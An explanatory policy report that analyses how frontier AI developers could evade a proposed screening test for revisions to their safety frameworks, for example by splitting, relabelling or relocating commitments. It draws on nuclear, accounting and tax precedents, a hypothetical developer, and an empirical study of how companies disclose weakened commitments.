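# How Developers Could Game a Screening Test for Revisions to AI Safety Policies

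## Safety frameworks and the test their revisions could face

A safety framework is a public document in which a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) describes how it will test those models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers disclose changes to these documents, counts twelve developers that have published one.

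Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Some revisions correct typos, while others change the threshold at which a dangerous model has to wait for safeguards. A screening test would use a short set of questions to determine whether a revision could take effect immediately or first needed independent review by people outside the company. California and the European Union both regulate these revisions, but neither applies such a test. If one did, a developer in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to look for ways around it.

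### What a framework contains and who may change it

Frameworks consist of commitments, which are statements that bind the developer to a practice in terms ranging from "must" to "may". The most important commitments usually depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

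A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the High level, development may continue under security controls, but safeguards against misuse must be in place before the model is released to outside users.

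OpenAI staff run automated evaluations on each covered model before deployment and compile the results in a report. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs deeper study. If the group finds that it has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

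These thresholds can stop work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model until stricter security controls were in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The Infosecurity Magazine article also reported that OpenAI was looking to change the framework itself. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical, and it had a proper reason to do so, since the 2025 version left the Critical safeguards unspecified. Still, the passage with the most at stake was due for revision at about the time it began to apply.

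Developers control revisions to their own safety frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers whether new evidence justifies recommending an update. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company also briefs on its risk reports. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to list the changes in a changelog that it writes itself. It does not promise any delay between publishing a version and putting it into effect, and nobody outside the company's own governance has to agree to the changes.

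Anthropic has used this power often, publishing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The latest version corrects typing errors, narrows guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, and redefines the threshold for automated AI research. A test that gave one answer for the whole document would treat the typo corrections and the new threshold alike, so it makes more sense to test each commitment separately.

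A company can sometimes loosen its safeguards without revising its policy, and a test that screens revisions would miss the change. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Its conditions are that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and that OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

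### The legal duties on revision

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. The copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, lists ten matters the framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties to assess risk, and how the developer will revisit and update the framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

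The act requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The act does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out soon after enactment.

The word "material" makes the provision resemble a screening test, because a developer must decide whether a change is material to know whether it owes the public a justification. However, that decision affects only what the developer must publish. The developer may operate under a material modification for up to 30 days before publishing it, and publication does not start any review. The act also sets no standard for the justification, beyond a general ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about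 compliance with the framework.

A developer can weaken its framework and still meet the duty to comply, because the duty covers whatever the framework currently contains and the developer writes the framework. For example, a company that finds a six-month testing cycle too short can change it to a year, publish its reasons, and comply fully with the new cycle.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary means for model providers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers providers of the most advanced models, and the text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code adopt a framework and undertake to keep it at least "state-of-the-art". The duties on revision are more detailed than California's:

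- With any update, whatever its size, the signatory includes a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date.
- The signatory assesses its own framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It does so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, has been or will be materially undermined, for instance after a serious incident or a large change in how it develops models.
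- Within five business days of confirming an update, the signatory gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, unredacted access to it.

The yearly assessment comes closest to a substantive review. The signatory assesses whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both now and over the next 12 months, and records any failures to follow the framework. But the signatory carries out the assessment itself, and it judges whether the framework is adequate, not whether the last update weakened it. A company could considerably loosen a framework that was more than adequate and still judge it adequate.

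The five days run from confirmation, and under the Code each signatory's own framework describes how it will determine that an update is confirmed. The AI Office therefore receives a finished decision, and the update does not have to wait for a review. The office could object that the new version falls short of the state of the art, so the Code has a minimum standard that SB 53 lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, which would help an official reconstruct what happened.

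Both sets of rules call for developers to explain a change, but Zhu argues that neither requires the explanation to identify each altered commitment. There is a reasonable case for requiring no more than this. Knowledge about AI risk changes quickly, Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and a company that had to wait for permission might delay changes that strengthen its policy as well as those that weaken it. A screening test is meant to require prior review only for the changes that need it.

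### A model from nuclear regulation

Nuclear plants in the United States have worked under a rule of this kind since 1962. Operators constantly replace equipment, rewrite procedures and run tests. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which of these changes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, must approve in advance. The current text is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

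The baseline for judging a change under the rule is the plant's final safety analysis report, which the operator submits to the NRC. The report describes the plant's structures and systems, the performance they must achieve, and the analyses showing that they will work in an accident. An operator may change the plant or procedures described in the report, or run a test that the report does not describe, without first obtaining a licence amendment if doing so would not require a change to the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, and would not meet any of eight criteria.

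Under four of the criteria, a change needs approval if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already covered by the report, the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more require approval if the change could create a type of accident that the report does not address, or a malfunction with a different result from those it addresses. The seventh requires approval for a change that exceeds or alters a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the eighth for a departure from the calculation methods used in the plant's safety analyses.

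Only the first four criteria contain the words "more than a minimal increase". An operator needs approval to alter a barrier limit by any amount. Without approval, an operator may adjust an element of a method only if the results stay conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved it for that use.

In practice an operator first checks that no more specific regulation governs the change, then follows two steps described in Southern Company's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE) For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2022), an industry paper on applying the rule to new reactor designs. The first step is the screen, an early judgement on whether the change has any potential to require approval. If it has none, the operator goes ahead. Otherwise the operator moves to the evaluation, which is slower and more expensive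 and applies the eight criteria one at a time.

Suppose an operator wants to repaint one cooling pump and replace another with a model that takes longer to reach full flow. Repainting affects no function that the report describes, so it screens out. The slower pump could affect one, so engineers evaluate it. One of their eight questions is whether the delay would make the consequences of a pipe break more than minimally worse. If any answer is yes, the operator needs the NRC's approval to install the pump. If all eight are no, it can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining its answers and send the NRC a summary in a report at least every 24 months.

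The rule settles who must approve a change, and Southern Company stresses that it "is not a determination of safety nor of overall acceptability". After a yes, the NRC may still find the slower pump acceptable, and a change that the operator makes on its own authority must also satisfy every other regulation. The same would hold for AI frameworks. Sending a revision to review would not mean that the developer had done anything wrong, and the reviewers might well approve it.

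The baseline also changes over time, because for the purposes of the rule the safety report includes any changes the operator has made under the rule since last updating the document. An operator who replaces a pump this year compares next year's proposal with the plant as it is with the new pump.

The rule does not transfer cleanly to AI, for two reasons. First, a plant's safety report analyzes particular accidents, so engineers can ask whether a change makes an accident more frequent or more severe. AI developers have few such analyses. When Anthropic dropped a fixed safety buffer from its testing method in 2024, it explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. A test for frameworks therefore has to rely on the wording of commitments and treat a weaker commitment as a sign of higher risk, which it sometimes is not. Second, a plant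 operator files its safety report with a regulator as part of licensing, but an AI developer writes its first framework alone, and no outside body has to judge whether it is adequate before later versions are measured against it.

### Northlake and the simple test

This report uses an invented developer, Northlake, to show where a test can fail. Northlake's framework contains six commitments. Each resembles something a real company has written, although Northlake sometimes promises more.

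| | Northlake's commitment | Nearest real text |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Evaluate any model with 4 times the effective compute of the last one evaluated | Anthropic, 2024: full assessment at 4 times the effective compute |
| C2 | Re-evaluate every 6 months | Anthropic, 2024: or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training |
| C3 | Have outsiders test each model before release | OpenAI: outside evaluation if the company deems deeper testing warranted, "when available and feasible" |
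| C4 | Protect model weights from every employee without authorised access | Anthropic, 2025: a security standard that leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope |
| C5 | Apply top safeguards if a model doubles the pace of AI research | Anthropic, 2026: a threshold at double the rate of AI progress |
| C6 | Release no model above a capability threshold until safeguards are verified | OpenAI: no deployment at High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |

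Effective compute, in C1, combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and twice the efficiency of its predecessor has four times the effective compute, and Northlake would have to evaluate it. Model weights, in C4, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

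The doubling in C5 is steeper than it sounds, because Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Suppose that a screening test checks only whether each of Northlake's revisions weakens any commitment by more than a minor amount. A revision weakens a commitment if it makes the commitment require less, cover less or trigger later, or if it lets outsiders check or see less of what the developer does. Changes to numbers count as minor up to 25%, while whoever applies the test has to judge changes to wording. The tolerance for small changes comes from the first four nuclear criteria, though the nuclear rule attaches no percentage to "minimal".

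The test works reasonably well on ordinary revisions. If Northlake lengthens the interval in C2 from 6 months to 7, the change is about 17% and takes effect at once. Lengthening it to 9 months would be a 50% change and would go to review. Shortening it to 4 months would strengthen the commitment, so it would not need review. Deleting C3 would go to review without any calculation.

The percentage is still a crude measure of change. Northlake could raise the trigger in C5 from 2 times the normal pace to 2.5 times, a change of exactly 25%, and the revision would pass the test. On the 9-fold baseline, the growth in effective compute that trips the safeguards would rise from 81-fold in a year to 9^2.5, or 243-fold. The same 25% applied to C1 would move the trigger only from 4 times to 5 times. It would be better to measure the change to C5 on the scale of effective compute, but then somebody would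 have to choose the right scale for every number in the framework, and the test would no longer be simple.

Five other features keep the test simple, and each one leaves an opening for a developer:

- Whoever applies the test compares the new text with the version immediately before it. Northlake can split a large change into small ones.
- They accept the developer's description of the revision, so Northlake can call a substantive change a clarification.
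- They read only the public framework. Northlake can move a commitment into another document.
- They treat all dates alike, which lets Northlake time a revision around the release of a model.
- They take the old text as the standard, and Northlake can write that text vaguely in advance.

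## What counts as gaming, and what the record of revisions shows

Gaming a screening test means weakening a commitment in a way that gets the revision past the test without review. Suppose Northlake's commitment C3 requires outsiders to test each model before release. Northlake changes it to require testing by "independent experts" and describes the edit as updated terminology. A separate team of Northlake's own staff could now qualify. Whoever applies the simple test accepts the developer's description, so the edit takes effect at once.

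### Leaving intent out

The definition covers what the revision did to the commitment and how it got past the test, but not Northlake's reasons for the change, because outsiders cannot see them. A lawyer might have swapped the phrase only to match another company policy. Judging motive would require access to drafts and internal messages, and people who worked on the same revision may have had different reasons for it. Outsiders also cannot see how the text relates to practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer might tighten its internal processes while simplifying its public document.

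Because of this choice, "gaming" will sometimes describe people who meant no harm. Here the word means only that a weakening did not go to review when it should have, and is not an accusation.

An open weakening is not gaming, even if it is a bad change, because the developer presents it as a weakening. If Northlake lengthens the interval in C2 from 6 months to 12 and says so in its changelog, the change goes to review. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally, in version 3.0 of its policy, was also open, since the company announced it and gave its reasons.

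Honest drafting errors are harder to separate from gaming. If an editor moves C6 into a table and drops the word "verified", Northlake may now release a dangerous model once safeguards exist, even if nobody has verified them. This change meets the definition of gaming, and on the day of the revision nobody outside the company can tell whether it was a mistake. If it was, Northlake can restore the word as soon as somebody points out the omission. If Northlake keeps the shorter text after that, it has adopted the weakening, and it no longer matters how the word was lost.

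Developers also revise their policies because they have learned something. Northlake might find from two years of records that its models barely change between re-evaluations, and propose moving C2 from 6 months to 9. The proposal goes to review along with the records. But a revision made for a good reason can still be gaming. If Northlake got the same change past the test by calling it a "calendar alignment", that would be gaming, because nobody outside the company would have checked the records.

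### How Zhu traced the revisions

No developer has yet faced a screening test of this kind, so there are no recorded cases of one being gamed. The nearest evidence is about whether a reader can learn what changed in a revised framework from the developer's own description. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and every accompanying changelog, redline (a marked-up copy showing each textual change) and announcement. Only seven of the twelve had published more than one labelled version.

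From those seven, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each pair, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer text to every commitment in the older one, then searched the newer text for commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries, each given one of six labels: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated (to another document or a non-binding section), or added. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened.

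A change was material if it altered the commitment in at least one of six dimensions. Northlake's commitments can illustrate them:

| Dimension | Example of a material change |
|---|---|
| Scope | C3 covers each flagship model, where it had covered each model |
| Threshold or trigger | C1 applies at 6 times the effective compute, up from 4 |
| Responsible actor | Northlake staff do the testing in C3 in place of outsiders |
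| Strength | Northlake "aims to" re-evaluate under C2, where it had promised to |
| Disclosure | Northlake drops a promise to publish test results, had C3 contained one |
| Consequence | Crossing a threshold in C6 leads to extra monitoring and no longer blocks release |

Zhu ranked wording by strength, with "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally recommendations. There is no minimum size for a material change, so lengthening C2 from 6 months to 7 would count, although the simple test treats it as minor.

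Zhu then classified each material change by what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. A change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the reader would learn neither that the commitment had changed nor in which direction. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so the disclosure figures come from the other eight pairs, which belong to six developers.

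Two rates follow, depending on how one treats partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### Mostly weaker, and often hard to spot

The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. In the partially announced cases, a developer wrote something like "we made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive" without saying which requirements had changed.

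Strict rates ran from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The rates also depend on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Most of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Across all 12 pairs, including xAI's, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). Excluding any one developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%.

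The 75% figure shows that when developers changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it. It doesn't show that frameworks as a whole shrank by anything like that much, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026. If all 173 counted as strengthenings, the share of weakenings would be 48%.

A screening test would need to catch the weakenings, and Zhu's counts show how many of them a reader could find from the developers' descriptions:

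| | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakenings | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthenings | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Additions | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The weakenings row matters most for a test that relies on the developer's description. Someone applying such a test to these revisions would have had a clear statement of the change for fewer than a third of the weakenings, and no sign of it for another third. For the rest, the changelog had only a vague line, and finding the change would have depended on whether the person went on to check the text itself.

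Longer descriptions did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words, yet a reader could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from it. The strict rate tended to be lower where developers listed more separate items, though eight pairs are too few to measure this well. Narrative and itemised descriptions differed by about eight points, which could easily be chance.

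### How far to trust the numbers

No one but Zhu coded the changes by hand. A language model did the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after finding one error in a spot check of 45. All the later reliability checks also used language models. The models were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions.

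Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The models' agreement with Zhu was very high on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its direction (0.92 for both). It was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

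Most of these disagreements concerned the line between announced and partially announced, which affects the strict rate. On the sample, Zhu's strict rate was 58% and the two models' were 52% and 55%, so the choice of coder made little difference. The lenient rate has been less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes moved from silent to partially announced.

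The finding that developers disclose weakenings less than strengthenings would most suggest concealment, but it is the weakest of the three. On the strict reading, the odds that a weakening was silent were about twice those for a strengthening (odds ratio 2.12, p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference well within chance (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). Developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but gave the direction less often for weakenings. The strict test also treats the changes as independent, although changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. Half of the eight pairs contain four strengthenings or fewer.

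Zhu's counts for each pair also show that the gap depends on one developer. Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions, but 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, so the 18-point gap becomes a six-point gap in the opposite direction.

Finally, nobody has applied the same measure to revisions of comparable documents, such as bank risk policies or hospital protocols, so it is impossible to say whether 64% is unusually high. That figure could be normal for any organisation summarising its own edits to a long document.

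### The study behind the July 2026 radio report

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a review in which leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The review is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

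This supports Zhu's finding on direction, because here human experts, rather than language models, judged that commitments had become weaker. The evidence is far narrower, though, because the reviewers graded each company's framework as a whole and did not compare versions commitment by commitment. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-, in the same review that criticised the company's retreat. A framework can be the best available and still be weaker than its predecessor, and a screening test measures only the change from the predecessor.

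The index also does not support the word "quietly", since the reviewers did not measure how well companies disclosed their changes. Zhu coded several of the best-known retreats as openly disclosed. Anthropic explained the end of its unilateral pause, OpenAI listed in its changelog the clause that lets it lower safeguards when a competitor does without them, and Meta stated in its changelog that it had relaxed its rule on releasing high-risk models. "Quietly" fits Google DeepMind better, because it did not fully announce 23 weakenings.

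The reviewers' judgements also warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panellists share its concerns. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it could not independently verify their claims.

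### Should we expect developers to game a test?

The argument for expecting developers to game the test has three premises, each partly true: developers gain from looser rules, they write both the rules and the description of each change, and outsiders see little else. If all three were fully true, a developer would sometimes want to weaken a rule without review and would be able to do so.

Developers do gain from looser rules when a commitment would block or delay a release. A company that binds itself while its rivals do not can lose time and customers. The index's reviewers saw a sign of this in competitor clauses like OpenAI's, which they said encourage a collective race to the bottom. But developers also gain from looking careful. They added 173 commitments in the revisions that Zhu traced, and five of the nine companies filled in the institute's survey, which its chair said had attracted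 almost no interest at first.

Zhu's strict rate of silent changes was lower for commitments about triggers and thresholds (60%) and about the consequences of crossing a threshold (53%) than for those about testing methods (72%) and internal governance (78%). One might expect the opposite if developers were hiding the changes that matter most to a release. The pattern looks more like developers announcing the headline changes and neglecting to mention the rest, though the figures combine weakenings with other changes, and Zhu did not test the differences between categories.

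Developers write both the text and its description, but this does not show that they use the description to hide anything. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. When specialists divide up the work, none of them sees how the small departures add up. At an AI company, the staff who write the changelog would record the changes they had in mind and miss those that other teams made. These omissions would not require anyone to conceal anything, and there would be no reason for them to favour changes that weaken the policy.

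The other explanation is decoupling, a concept Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. An organisation that practises it keeps a formal structure for outsiders to see and runs its actual work separately. It would tend to advertise new safeguards and say less about the ones it loosens.

Zhu reads the large number of partial announcements as a sign of structural secrecy, because changelogs summarise by theme. Zhu reads the gap between weakenings and strengthenings as a sign of decoupling, but the evidence for this is thin because so much of the gap depends on the strict reading and on Google DeepMind. Zhu does not infer intent from the gap, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about new safeguards. Structural secrecy alone can cause problems for a screening test, because a test that relies on a developer's description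 will miss any weakening that the developer's staff overlooked.

Anthropic's redlines are the best evidence that a developer will sometimes give up control over how its revisions are described. Anthropic has published them for five of its eight revisions, though nothing required it to. (Zhu's text gives the total as seven, but the version list in the appendix shows eight.) Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. The redline marked all five changes. On the strict reading, the changelog and version history that Anthropic published alongside it did not disclose two of them.

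Anthropic did not, however, publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. A redline of such a thorough rewrite may have marked nearly everything and been of little use, or Anthropic may find redlines easier to publish when they would reveal less. The record is consistent with either explanation.

Outsiders can see much more of what developers write than of what they do. The institute's reviewers had no way to check whether companies followed their own frameworks. But anyone with both versions of a framework can compare them, and Zhu did so using only public documents, though 14 of the files had to come from the Internet Archive. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also keeps a running log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

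Readers can therefore find the weakenings by comparing two long documents side by side, but little currently depends on whether anyone does. If a screening test relied on the developer's description, the wording of a changelog could decide whether a release had to wait for reviewers, and developers would be more tempted to word it favourably than they were for any of the revisions in Zhu's record. The threat of punishment for a misleading description might reduce that temptation. California's ban on misleading statements about compliance took effect in January 2026, and the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. These figures show no sign of improvement, but the numbers are too small to show that the law had no effect.

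## Splitting a large change into small ones

Splitting means using several small revisions to make a weakening that would have gone to review if made all at once. Under the simple test, Northlake can loosen a number by 25%, wait until the revised version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, and loosen it by 25% again.

A series of small changes is not always splitting. Northlake might lengthen the interval in C2 from 6 months to 7 and, in its next revision, raise the trigger in C5 from 2 times the normal pace to 2.1 times. Northlake would gain nothing by spreading these changes over two revisions, because even if it made both on the same day, each would be minor and neither would go to review.

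A developer may also make a series of small changes because it is learning. Northlake might raise the trigger in C1 from 4 to 5 after a year of uneventful evaluations, then to 6.25 after another. The numbers would be the same if Northlake had planned the whole series in advance. The difference between learning and splitting is the evidence behind each step, which reviewers can weigh and a screening test cannot. It therefore makes sense to send the total change to reviewers once it is large, whatever the reason for it.

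Anthropic once made this kind of change in a single step. Its first policy required a full evaluation every three months, and in October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months. It explained on its page of policy updates that it had missed one deadline by three days and that the short interval led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing better. The simple test would have sent this 100% change to review. Four revisions, to 3.75, 4.69, 5.86 and finally 6 months, would have reached the same interval without review.

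### Two ways to measure the same change

Suppose Northlake raises the trigger in C1 four times, by 25% each time. Each revision can be measured as a rolling change, against the preceding version, or as an anchored change, against the last version that independent reviewers examined.

rolling change = (new value − value in the preceding version) ÷ value in the preceding version

anchored change = (new value − value in the last reviewed version) ÷ value in the last reviewed version

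| Revision | Trigger in C1 | Rolling change | Anchored change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reviewed version | 4 times | | |
| 1 | 5 times | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.25 times | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 7.81 times | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | 9.77 times | 25% | 144% |

Under the rolling measure, all four revisions take effect immediately, and the trigger ends at 2.4 times its original value. Under the anchored measure, revision 2 goes to review, so Northlake can raise the trigger only to 5 on its own authority.

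Four revisions need not take long. Anthropic, for example, published four between 2 April and 8 July 2026. If Northlake's effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a 4-fold increase takes about seven and a half months and a 9.77-fold increase takes more than twelve. C2 would still require a re-evaluation every 6 months, but Northlake could stretch that interval to 14.6 months in the same four revisions. The longest possible gap between evaluations would then rise from 6 months to just over 12, without anyone outside the company having looked at either commitment.

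### The same problem in company accounts

Accountants have a similar problem with small errors that build up over the years. In 2006 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, addressed it in Staff Accounting Bulletin 108. In the bulletin's example, a company overstates what it owes by another $20 each year, so by the fifth year its balance sheet is wrong by $100.

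Some companies measured such errors by the "rollover" method, a form of rolling comparison that counts only the error that arose in the current year. In year five that is $20, and if $20 is too small to matter, the company doesn't correct the accounts. It can do the same every year while the total error on the balance sheet grows.

Other companies used the "iron curtain" method, which counts the whole error left on the balance sheet at the end of the year, whenever it arose. That gives $100 in year five. This method resembles the anchored comparison, but it also misses some errors. Suppose the company overstated its debts by a total of $80 over four good years, when $80 was small next to its profits. In a bad fifth year it removes the overstatement, which adds $80 to that year's profit. The balance sheet is now correct, so the iron curtain method counts no error, although the extra profit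 belongs to earlier years.

The SEC staff told companies to measure errors both ways and to correct the accounts if either figure was material. A test for frameworks needs both measures for the same reason. Suppose Northlake tightens C1 from 4 to 2, wins praise for it, and loosens it to 5 a year later. The anchored change is only 25%, because the last reviewed value was 4. The rolling change, from 2 to 5, is 150%, which triggers a review.

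Using both measures might discourage a developer from voluntarily tightening a commitment, because it will need a review to loosen it again. Northlake could avoid this by setting an end date for a stricter trigger in advance, so that its expiry would not count as a revision.

The bulletin also covered errors that had accumulated before it was issued. Companies that had properly used one method could correct them once, by adjusting their opening balances, without reissuing past accounts. Anyone introducing a screening test would face a similar choice about the first anchor, because there would be no reviewed version to start from. Using whatever text is in force on the starting date would be simple, but it would accept every earlier weakening without review.

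### Deciding which changes belong together

The anchored comparison works when a developer repeatedly revises the same number. It does not help when a large change is spread across different commitments, or when one revision makes sense only because of another. Courts and regulators have developed several rules for deciding when to treat separate steps as one.

US courts do this in tax cases under the step transaction doctrine. For example, a person might try to make a large taxable gift to her children by giving shares to several friends, each gift small enough to escape tax, if the friends then pass the shares on to the children. A court can ignore the detour and tax one gift. Courts have used three tests to decide whether steps belong together:

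- Under the binding commitment test, a court combines the steps if, when the first took place, the parties were already legally bound to take the later ones.
- Under the end result test, it combines them if the parties intended from the outset to reach the final outcome.
- Under the interdependence test, it combines them if the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

A court may combine the steps if the facts meet any one of the tests. Northlake's four revisions of C1 would probably meet none of them. A company does not legally bind itself to future revisions of its own policy. Northlake may have intended the final figure of 9.77 from the outset, but only internal documents would show that. The steps are not interdependent either, because moving the trigger from 4 to 5 saves evaluation work even if Northlake never raises it again. For a number that rises in small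 steps, subtracting the original value from the latest one works better than any of these tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a rule that depends less on intent. Under its New Source Review programme, a plant needs a permit for a project that would raise emissions significantly, which for sulphur dioxide means 40 tons a year or more. An owner could avoid the permit by splitting a 60-ton project into two of 30 tons. The EPA therefore adds projects together if they are "substantially related", meaning they depend on each other technically or economically. A larger furnace and the conveyor required to feed it at full rate would count as one project. The EPA does not combine projects merely because they happen close in time or both serve the plant's general purpose. It presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated, though evidence can show otherwise.

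The EPA published this interpretation in January 2009, put it on hold before it took effect, and reinstated it in November 2018. States that run their own approved permit programmes do not have to adopt it.

The nuclear industry's guidance is stricter about grouping changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2000), the industry's trade association, submitted NEI 96-07, its guidelines for applying the 50.59 rule, to the NRC, which endorsed them in a regulatory guide. Under the guidelines, engineers evaluate each element of a change separately, but they may link elements that are interdependent, as when a bigger pump requires more cooling water, or that together address one design or operating problem. They must evaluate unconnected changes separately even if the plant makes them at the same time.

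This caution is needed because grouping can hide a harmful change as well as reveal one. An operator that could bundle freely might pair a change that makes an accident more likely with an unrelated improvement and report that the package was neutral. A developer could do the same by announcing a weaker C1 and a stricter C2 as a single "rebalancing" of its tests. Engineers apply the rule's criteria one at a time, so better protection against the consequences of an accident cannot make up for a higher chance of one.

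NEI 96-07 does not add up the effects of unrelated changes over the years. Its successor for new reactor designs, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), leaves the combined effect of such changes on the safety report to a separate regulation, which requires operators to keep the report up to date. Updating the report does not trigger a review.

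### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The best real case for testing these ideas is the threshold that Northlake's C5 is modelled on. Anthropic rewrote it three times between February and July 2026. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 have no redline, so readers must compare the full texts to trace the changes.

Before March 2025, Anthropic's policy had a single threshold for AI research, which a model crossed if it could either do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Version 2.1 split this threshold into two, each with different safeguards. The safeguards refer to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of protections. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, and ASL-4 security would also protect against states.

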